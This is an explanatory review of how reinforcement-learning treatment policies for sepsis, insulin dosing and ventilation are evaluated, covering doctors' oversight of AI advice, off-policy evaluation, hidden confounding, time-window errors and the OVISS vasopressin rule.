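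Even on the more generous count, about 6 of the 76 unsafe doses would have reached the patient without a doctor challenging them. Like the recovery controller for walking robots, the doctor's check reduces how often harm happens but not how severe it is.

Junior doctors stopped unsafe advice slightly less often than senior doctors, but the difference could be due to chance. They asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. A hospital that lets junior doctors use such a system would need someone available to give second opinions.

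The advice had an effect even when doctors didn't follow it. They changed their own prescription in 105 of the 228 cases after seeing the recommendation. The researchers measured the effect with the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it. Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.2, sees a recommendation of 0.8 and settles on 0.32. The influence is 0.12/0.6, or 0.2, so the doctor has rejected the recommendation but still raised the dose by more than half. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which reduces the danger somewhat.

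### The nurse and the unread chart

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, from a script, to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. This persuaded 2 of the 38 doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe dose to let it go ahead. Both were junior. With so few doctors, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent. The nurse was an actor whom the doctors had just met, and a trusted colleague or a consultant who likes the system might have been more persuasive.

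The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they didn't pay more attention to the explanations on it or look back more at the chart, the monitor or the patient.

This suggests that the doctors recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen. A doctor who has decided on 0.1 and sees a recommendation ten times as large can tell that something is wrong without rereading the chart. This comparison works well for large errors, but it would do little to reveal that both the doctor and the system had missed the same blood test result, because that would require looking at the patient's data again.

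Whether doctors stop a dosing error also depends on whether they already have a dose in mind. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for doctors supervising such a system, who can either work out their own answer first, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly. The experiment required doctors to work out their own answer every time, which is safer but slower, so it provides little information about doctors who see the recommendation first.

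### Busy wards and small errors

The doctors in the experiment had about seven minutes per patient and were under no time pressure. If an agent gave new advice every four hours for each of 20 patients, doctors would have to review 120 recommendations a day, which would take 14 hours at seven minutes each. A ward that adopted the system to save time would probably make the reviews much shorter.

Hazardous recommendations would also be less frequent than in the experiment, where they made up a third of the total. Suppose that 1.9 percent of an agent's recommendations are hazardous, as with the retrained AI Clinician, and that doctors stop safe and hazardous doses at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop about 160 of the 192 hazardous ones and about 2,800 of the others. Only about one in 19 of the recommendations they stopped would be hazardous.

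Doctors who learn that most of their objections are unnecessary may stop objecting, much as the Uber operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. Nobody has measured how much less often doctors would object to sepsis advice as a result. The experiment lasted about an hour, but a doctor might use such a system for years.

The unsafe doses in the experiment were also extreme, which made them easier to notice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors' own first doses varied widely even when they had identical information. A moderately wrong recommendation could fall within that range, and few doctors would have a clear reason to reject it.

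Small errors can also add up. An extra 60 millilitres of fluid an hour would look unremarkable at any single review, but it comes to 1.4 litres over a day and 10 litres over a week, unless the patient's kidneys remove it. A reviewer who compares each dose only with the previous one would never see a large change. Showing a running total of fluid on the screen would make such errors much easier to notice.

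Doctors may also be less likely to catch errors that they would make themselves. In the MIMIC-III records, they left very low blood pressure untreated about half the time. An agent trained on those records may also recommend leaving it untreated, and a doctor who considers that normal has no reason to object.

Rejecting too much advice can also harm patients. In the experiment, doctors would have stopped 29 percent of the doses that the researchers considered safe. If an agent ever chooses doses better than doctors do, some of its best advice will look wrong to them. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers labelled the advice themselves and the patients were mannequins with no real outcomes.

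Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened outcomes when a hospital used it. The system didn't choose doses, and staff still had to decide how to respond to its alerts.

### When the agent gives the dose

If a pump carried out the AI Clinician's recommendations automatically, doctors would have to notice a bad dose and interrupt it. If the doctor were called away, the pump would give the new dose, whereas with advice alone the patient would stay on the existing treatment. Doctors in the experiment answered questions about automatic delivery, but only while they were standing in front of the screen with nothing else to do.

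An automatic sepsis system would also leave doctors less time to stop an error. A doctor who returns after ten minutes can stop a fluid overdose when less than a cup has gone in, but too much vasopressor may already have caused a stroke by then. The system would therefore most need limits on vasopressors, because they act fastest.

### Insulin pumps that work without a doctor

Some people with type 1 diabetes already use automated insulin delivery systems, which consist of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a program that sets the dose. These systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, day and night, so no doctor could approve each dose. The user can intervene, but most people can't count on waking up in time to do so at night.

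The most urgent danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can be fatal. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, but this normally takes hours and gives more warning. An error of a few units of insulin can be serious. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, two unneeded units at a level of 120 could in principle lower it to 20. The body would usually prevent some of that fall, and so would a snack if the person were awake to eat it.

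A pump can't remove insulin once it is under the skin. It can only stop giving more, so designers limit the dose in advance or divide it. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes a study of a divided dose. Before a fatty meal, the pump gave half the dose at once and the rest over four hours. If the controller then signalled the pump to stop insulin, the pump cancelled the rest of the dose.

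Suppose the full dose is 8 units. The pump gives 4 at the start and 1 more in the first hour. If glucose then starts falling too fast, the safeguard holds back the last 3 units, but the 5 already given continue to act. A maximum dose would limit the harm even when the controller fails to detect the fall.

Some experimental devices can give glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, as well as stop insulin. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* describes a test of a controller that gives glucagon while it suspends insulin, in people who received deliberately overestimated doses of mealtime insulin. Glucagon lets the device actively counter an overdose, but this approach needs a second drug and a working sensor.

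Automation can reduce hypoglycaemia even without remote monitoring. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports an unmonitored trial in 36 adults at home. Time with glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre fell from 3.5 percent with an ordinary pump and sensor to 1.6 percent with the automated system. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, tested a system that doesn't need users to enter meal doses. MedTech Dive reports that users spent a median of 0.14 percent of the time below range and had no severe hypoglycaemia.

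These results show that a machine can dose a dangerous drug safely without a doctor approving each dose, but they don't show that an agent that learned its own dosing rule would be safe. The 36-person trial used model predictive control, in which a program forecasts glucose with a fixed set of equations and picks the dose with the best forecast. Its designers had also made it less aggressive than an earlier version to make it safer. MedTech Dive doesn't describe Insulet's algorithm as reinforcement learning.

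### Reinforcement learning in people with diabetes

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-day test in which 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses chosen by a reinforcement learning agent. The agent learned from the records of 12,981 patients. It was trained using a model that predicted how a patient's glucose would respond, and it also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

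Average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre between the first and last day of treatment. Patients spent 1.2 percent of the first day below 70 and 1.3 percent of the last. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients the true rate could be as high as about one in six. The trial had no control group, so hospital meals and closer attention may explain part of the improvement.

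The trial tested the agent and the doctors together. The doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the agent's recommendations and could reject the rest. If any of the rejected doses was dangerous, the doctors are partly responsible for the clean safety record. Wang and colleagues do not report what would have happened if a pump had delivered every recommended dose.

The patient model's glucose predictions were inaccurate enough to allow such errors, missing by about 40 milligrams per decilitre on average on test data. A predicted level of 100 could easily turn out to be 60, which is already hypoglycaemia. In an earlier study with 20 patients, doctors adopted 77.5 percent of the agent's plans when they reviewed them again after at least two weeks, nearly a third more than at first. The researchers interpret this as growing trust, but it could also mean that the doctors were checking less carefully.

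Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, tested a slower kind of learning in people with type 1 diabetes. A fatty meal calls for more insulin, while exercise after a meal calls for less, and the right adjustment varies from person to person. According to the trial design on Syfrah, participants entered their meals and exercise into an app for about four months. The app calculated each dose, and participants received updated dosing settings every week.

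Here the patient is the person who checks the dose. People who have injected insulin for years may notice a dose twice their usual one, but they expect the app to adjust for pizza or a run, so they may mistake a wrong adjustment for a good one. The weekly updates help because a bad setting has to stay in place until the next update to do repeated harm, and a person with a glucose sensor may notice the pattern sooner.

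Researchers at the University of Virginia went further and planned to let an insulin pump act on an agent's output. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a trial in 16 adults with type 1 diabetes. The trial adds a feature trained by reinforcement learning to an existing automated system so that users don't have to enter anything. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the trial based partly on computer simulations.

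The participants use the standard system at home for the first week. In the second week, they try both versions in supervised 18-hour sessions, and in the third they use the new version at home while staff monitor them remotely. This order gives staff a chance to catch a dangerous fault in person before the participants take the new version home. Remote monitoring is weaker because staff who see a falling glucose level still have to wake the participant or send help.

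CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* listed the trial as still recruiting in May 2025. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a longer study where adults use an "AI" version of the system for about nine weeks and complete most study visits by telephone.

Most other work has not reached patients. The Engineer's *Reinforcement learning shows promise for diabetes dosing* reports that researchers in Bristol used virtual patients because incorrect insulin doses carry a high risk. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes two reinforcement learning methods for pumps that need no meal announcements, at least one of which was tested on virtual patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses hospital records to compare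 an agent's doses with clinicians'. Another 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, calls such approaches "emerging research tools" rather than established parts of routine care.

The trials so far are too small to measure the rate of severe hypoglycaemia, the harm that matters most. Even if all 16 participants in the Virginia trial complete their week at home without a severe episode, the true rate could still be almost ten episodes per person per year.

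## Whether patient records can show that a treatment policy is harmful

Small trials can easily miss a rare severe harm, and they can find it only by exposing patients to it. Researchers would rather use existing hospital records to identify a dangerous policy before a trial. Off-policy evaluation is meant to do this by estimating how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody has used. Many developers offer this estimate as their main evidence that an agent treats patients well. Critics argue that a harmful policy can also score well, because the records don't show how patients respond to treatments that doctors avoid, or everything that guides doctors' choices.

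### Giving old records new weights

Importance weighting is the simplest form of off-policy evaluation. It works like the correction for hostile traffic in accelerated car tests. A record counts for more if the new policy would make the recorded choice more often than doctors did, and for less if it would make that choice less often. The weight of one patient's record is

weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × (p₃/q₃) × …

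with one fraction for each decision. Here p is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and q is the probability that doctors would.

Suppose doctors chose once between a high and a low dose of a drug for each of 1,000 patients with low blood pressure. They gave the high dose to one patient in ten, and a new policy would give it to nine in ten.

| Dose received | Patients | Deaths | Doctors' probability | New policy's probability | Weight of each record |
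|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Low | 900 | 180 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 |

The weighted number of deaths is 9 × 30 + 180/9 = 290, so the estimated death rate is 29 percent under the new policy, compared with 21 percent under the doctors. In this example, the records are enough to identify the policy as harmful before anyone uses it.

The estimate depends mostly on the 100 patients who received the high dose, because their records now carry 90 percent of the weight. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

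(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here it is about 123, so the 1,000 records are roughly as informative as 123 patients treated under the new policy would be.

Real treatment involves many decisions, and each one reduces the number of useful records. If the new policy always picks one particular dose, a record loses all its weight at the first decision where the doctor picked a different dose. The table shows how many of 10,000 records would keep any weight, assuming doctors agree with the policy equally often at every decision.

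| How often doctors agree with the policy | After 5 decisions | After 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 50% | 313 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that revises its doses every four hours makes 20 decisions in a little over three days. If doctors agree with each decision 80 percent of the time, only 115 of 10,000 patient records will match the agent's policy on all 20 and be usable for evaluating it. If the policy kills one extra patient in every 1,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of those deaths will appear in the 115 records.

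Doses that no doctor would give are harder to evaluate, because there are no records of them to reweight. Many developers therefore use fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on the records to predict the total future reward after each action. The model can produce an estimate for any dose, but its estimate for an extreme overdose is extrapolated from patients who received much less.

### What doctors knew but didn't record

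Weighting also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. A missing influence is called a hidden confounder. Suppose 200 patients have identical readings, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are close to death. The doctors mostly withhold a drug from those patients because they expect it won't help.

| How the patient looks to the doctor | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
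|---|---|---|
| Close to death | 11 of 20 (55%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Less ill | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All patients | 23 of 100 (23%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The drug kills an extra 5 patients in every 100 in both groups. But the records don't include how the patient looked, so an analyst sees only the last row, where the drug seems to cut deaths by almost half. An agent trained on these records would learn to give the drug to everyone, and off-policy evaluation would score that policy as an improvement. Analyzing a million similar records would lead to the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

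A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the drug. Researchers who have only records can adjust for measured differences between patients and estimate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the result.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known case is the AI Clinician, the sepsis agent whose hazardous doses Festor and colleagues later counted. According to *OVISS*, a review on the intensive care research website The Bottom Line, the agent's developers concluded in 2018 that it selected better treatments on average than doctors did. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended. A good policy would produce that pattern, but so would one that agrees with doctors mainly on patients who are easy to treat.

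Two critiques appeared in 2019. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked whether a reinforcement learning agent has access to all the variables that influence a decision, how many records bear on its policy, and whether it would behave as intended with new patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the treatment the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients, because a policy with good average results can still suggest a dangerous dose for one person.

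These criticisms also apply to claims of harm. If too few patient records match a policy, they cannot establish whether it prevents deaths or causes them.

### A timing error that test scores hide

In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shengpu Tang and colleagues described a more basic fault. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80 percent of the papers they examined that used reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including one of their own.

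The fault comes from dividing a patient's stay into windows of equal length, often four hours. Researchers summarise the patient's vital signs over each window and pair the summary with the treatment given in the same window. But the summary isn't complete until the window ends, and by then the treatment may already have changed the patient's condition.

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 50 mmHg from 8:00 to 9:00, when a doctor starts a vasopressor, and then stays at 75 until noon. The average from 8:00 to noon is about 69, so in the agent's data the doctor appears to have given a vasopressor to someone whose pressure was acceptable. Another patient gets no vasopressor and stays at 50 all morning, so the data pair very low pressure with no treatment. From enough pairs like these, the agent could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it and withhold it from those who do.

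Emory University reports that such agents would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. This figure is a share of kinds of condition rather than of patients, and it doesn't distinguish a slightly high dose from one that could cause a stroke.

Testing on separate patients doesn't reveal the fault if researchers prepare the test records in the same way, because the test then contains the same false pairs and the agent scores well for reproducing them. Researchers can correct the fault by shifting the treatments by one window, so that the agent sees only the summary from before each decision. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy trained with the fault left mortality unchanged, while correcting it reduced mortality by 8–10 percent. This estimated benefit has not been confirmed in patients, but the error in the order of events is real whatever the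 size of the benefit.

### Why shifting the windows may not be enough

The correction can create another false sequence. If the patient's blood pressure was normal from 4:00 to 8:00, the corrected data pair that normal reading with the vasopressor started at 9:00. The drop to 50 that prompted the treatment falls in the following window, so it looks like an effect of the drug.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin infusions in intensive care. They looked for glucose readings that were followed by an insulin change within the same window. The shifted arrangement put more than 70 percent of those pairs in the wrong order, even with one-hour windows.

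Averaging can also erase the most dangerous readings. If a patient's hourly glucose levels are 40, 120, 120 and 120 milligrams per decilitre, the four-hour average is 100. The hour of severe hypoglycaemia disappears from the record, so neither the agent nor anyone evaluating it can count that hour as harm.

Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients to test how this affects treatment. A trained agent acted as the doctor and changed the insulin at irregular times. The researchers then trained new agents on its records, either unchanged or divided into windows, and let them treat the virtual patients.

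Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and some scored up to 60 percent lower than agents trained on the unchanged records. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that agents trained on two-hour or four-hour windows would reach 1.5 to 3 times the doctor's performance, but they did no better than the doctor. A developer who trusted that prediction could have taken a harmful policy into a trial.

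The forecasts were reasonably accurate on the unchanged records, so off-policy evaluation can work when the data are faithful. However, the simulated doctor presumably had no information beyond its records, while a real doctor would also have unrecorded bedside impressions. Frost and colleagues also caution that their simulator may exaggerate the damage, because its patients are simpler than real ones and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors usually act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

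Shorter windows reduce the loss of detail. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that policies trained with one-hour or two-hour steps performed best overall in one of their set-ups, and their results support alternatives to the usual four-hour step. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 medical studies they reviewed used records resampled into regular intervals.

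### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

The largest recent claim for a learned sepsis policy concerns vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock. Doctors may add vasopressin if the patient's blood pressure stays low, but they disagree about when.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The agent learned from the records of 3,608 patients in California. Each hour, it received measurements such as blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and decided whether to start vasopressin.

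The researchers then applied the learned rule to 10,217 patients from other hospitals. Under the rule, 87 percent of them would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31 percent who received it from their doctors. Treatment would also have started earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on about half the dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' choices agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times the odds when they did not, with a 95 percent interval of 0.73 to 0.91.

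About 41 percent of these patients died in hospital. If agreeing with the rule really multiplied the odds of death by 0.81, mortality would fall from 41 percent to about 36 percent, or 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, presented the association as cause and effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues were more careful and called for randomised trials.

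Few of the records match the rule closely. The rule advised vasopressin for at least 5,698 patients who never received it, so the data cannot show how the drug would have affected them. It also advised vasopressin for 2,362 patients who did receive it, but doctors started the drug in the advised hour for only 338 of them. The Bottom Line adds that the weighting method gives little influence to cases where doctor and agent disagree, which are likely to involve the most difficult patients. The training method could also choose actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation, without penalty.

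### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce their result by itself. Because death was common, the calculation first converts the odds ratio into an approximate ratio of risks by taking its square root, which gives 0.9. Inverting this gives R = 1.11, and the threshold, called the E-value, is

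R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

To fully explain the association between agreement with the rule and death, a hidden factor would have to be linked to each of them by a ratio of at least 1.46. If the odds ratio were 0.91, the end of the interval closest to no effect, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough.

The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. A hospital that drains abscesses quickly might also start vasopressin early, and its patients would then do better even if the vasopressin made no difference.

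Severity of illness can also create large differences in death rates between treatment groups. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes a study in which patients who started vasopressin at a very high norepinephrine dose had nearly four times the odds of death of those who started at a low dose. Sicker patients need more norepinephrine, so this doesn't show that waiting to start vasopressin caused the deaths. After the researchers adjusted for severity, the number of hours since the onset of shock had no significant association with mortality.

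The OVISS team also checked whether the rule was associated with an outcome it could not plausibly affect, such as whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. They found no association, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, changed how the reward weighted its parts, or made distant rewards count for less.

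The reward itself is questionable because a policy could score well by delaying deaths. According to The Bottom Line, the reward gave 1 point for each hour of survival, deducted 20 for death, and added 1 to 3 for improvements such as a lower lactate level. Without bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24 points, and so does one who dies there after 44 hours. The reward also contained no direct penalty for harms that vasopressin can cause, such as cutting off the blood supply to the fingers or gut, so an evaluation based on it would not count them.

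### What the vasopressin trial tested

In October 2026, a team from Intermountain Health published a randomised trial of earlier and later vasopressin in 3,959 adults with septic shock. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to the trial design on Syfrah, each hospital followed one of two strategies each month, in a random sequence. One strategy recommended adding vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended adding it at 0.4.

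The table sets the figures in HealthDay (2026) beside those from OVISS.

| | Learned rule in OVISS | Doctors in OVISS | Trial, lower threshold | Trial, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% (advised) | 31% | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median dose of other vasopressors at the start | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Mortality | unknown | 41% in hospital | 31.8% at 28 days | 33.0% at 28 days |

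The trial's percentages of patients given vasopressin include only those whose care was most likely to differ between the strategies. The trial's doses are the highest that patients received before vasopressin, while those in OVISS cover norepinephrine alone. The comparison is therefore approximate, but the trial's two strategies resemble the learned rule and ordinary practice in how early they start vasopressin.

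Mortality differed by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance. If each strategy covered about half the patients, the 95 percent interval would run from mortality roughly 4 points lower with the earlier start to 2 points higher. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The median number of days without kidney replacement treatment, such as dialysis, was 29 under both strategies. In OVISS, patients treated in line with the rule had less than half the odds of needing such treatment.

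The trial weakens the general inference that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. It does not refute the learned rule, because no hospital used that rule. The trial's thresholds depended on a single number, while the rule also uses lactate, organ function and the time since shock began, so it might select patients who benefit from an early start and exclude others who would be harmed. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that three simple rules performed worse than the doctors in their records, but those rules started vasopressin only in more severe or prolonged shock, so the finding is little evidence about a threshold as low as 0.1.

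The trial also changed treatment less than the rule would. The share of patients given vasopressin differed by about 25 percentage points between the trial's strategies, compared with 56 points between the rule and the doctors. If the benefit is proportional to this difference, a gain of 5 points from the rule would correspond to a gain of about 2 points in the trial, too small for the trial to detect reliably.

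Giving vasopressin earlier and to more patients did not cause a large rise in deaths. Europa Press reports slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, but no significant effect on the outcomes that matter most to patients.

*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), a smaller study of records, suggests a danger that an overall death rate could miss. It examined 155 patients at one hospital, whose protocol called for vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Doctors treated 57 of these patients against the protocol. Among those who received vasopressin too early, 47 percent (about 9 of 19) developed a dangerous loss of blood flow or a new irregular heartbeat, compared with 18 percent (about 7 of 38) of those from whom doctors withheld it. The finding has the same weaknesses as the evidence in favour of an early start, because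 the numbers are small and doctors decided who got the drug early.

### Ventilators and simulated patients

Another favourable association involves VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues trained it on the records of 3,002 adults and on intensive care doctors' preferences, and published it in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care was closer to its advice had more days without a ventilator, with 5.0 more among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

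Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic that doctors may agree with the algorithm more often when patients are easier to manage. Information missing from the records could matter a great deal. A doctor may choose a gentle setting because the patient is already recovering, and the recovery then makes the setting look effective. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it used the same kind of records and could reflect the same hidden confounding.

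Developers can train agents on simulated patients instead of past records. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google study, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to conduct medical consultations with patients played by another language model. The 57,000 scenarios included patients who withheld information or tried to mislead the agent. In one, a woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks for its name. Some blood pressure drugs cause a swelling that can spread to the throat and block the airway, so an agent that doesn't ask may miss a potentially fatal reaction.

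With difficult simulated patients, training raised the share of cases with a good diagnosis from 81 to 88 percent. The agent also missed 31 percent fewer signs of a dangerous condition. In a blinded comparison, clinicians preferred the trained agent to the original model in 87.6 percent of 97 cases.

Each simulated case has a known diagnosis, so the researchers could count missed dangers directly instead of inferring them from doctors' choices. Counting red flags separately can also help reveal worse care for high-risk patients when the average score rises. But more than two-thirds of the earlier misses remained, and some may have been far more serious than others. The study could not measure deaths from missed diagnoses because the patients were simulated, and real patients may describe their symptoms in ways that no language model would. Liévin and colleagues say that the agent still needs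 testing with real patients.

### Learned policies tested on people

Few learned treatment policies have been tested on patients. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, published from 2016 to 2026, 45 relied entirely on past records, two used simulations, and three, including one on insulin, tested their agents prospectively on people. The only record of harms from such a policy described so far comes from a small study of insulin dosing, in which Wang and colleagues saw no severe hypoglycaemia in 16 patients whose doctors could reject the agent's advice.

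Outside insulin dosing, most prospective work has involved decisions that pose less immediate danger. The REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication. Liévin and colleagues also mention DoctorAgent-RL, an agent that learned to ask patients questions. Its developers tried it with real patients. A lack of harm in such work would be little evidence that an agent can set vasopressor doses safely.

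For sepsis, the evidence still comes mainly from records and mock patients. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) consider learned fluid strategies promising but describe most of the data as retrospective and useful for generating hypotheses. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients.

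A trial of the OVISS rule looks feasible. If the rule lowered mortality from 41 to 36 percent, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 percentage points, like the one in the vasopressin trial, it would need about 24,000 patients in each group.

Before such a trial, a hospital could run the agent on current patients without using its recommendations, and ask specialists to review the cases where it disagreed most with doctors. This would reveal some dangerous recommendations, including doses that no past doctor had given, but it wouldn't show what those doses would do. The Bottom Line's reviewer, Hrishee Vaidya, who also co-wrote the study of time windows, favours a clinical evaluation in which a person checks that the agent's decisions aren't dangerous.

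Investigators would need to count particular injuries as well as total deaths. Suppose a policy caused one fatal stroke in every 200 patients. In a group of 2,000, those 10 deaths would raise mortality by half a percentage point. That increase would be too small to stand out when a third of the patients die anyway. Ten strokes during high vasopressor doses, with none in the comparison group, would be much easier to notice.
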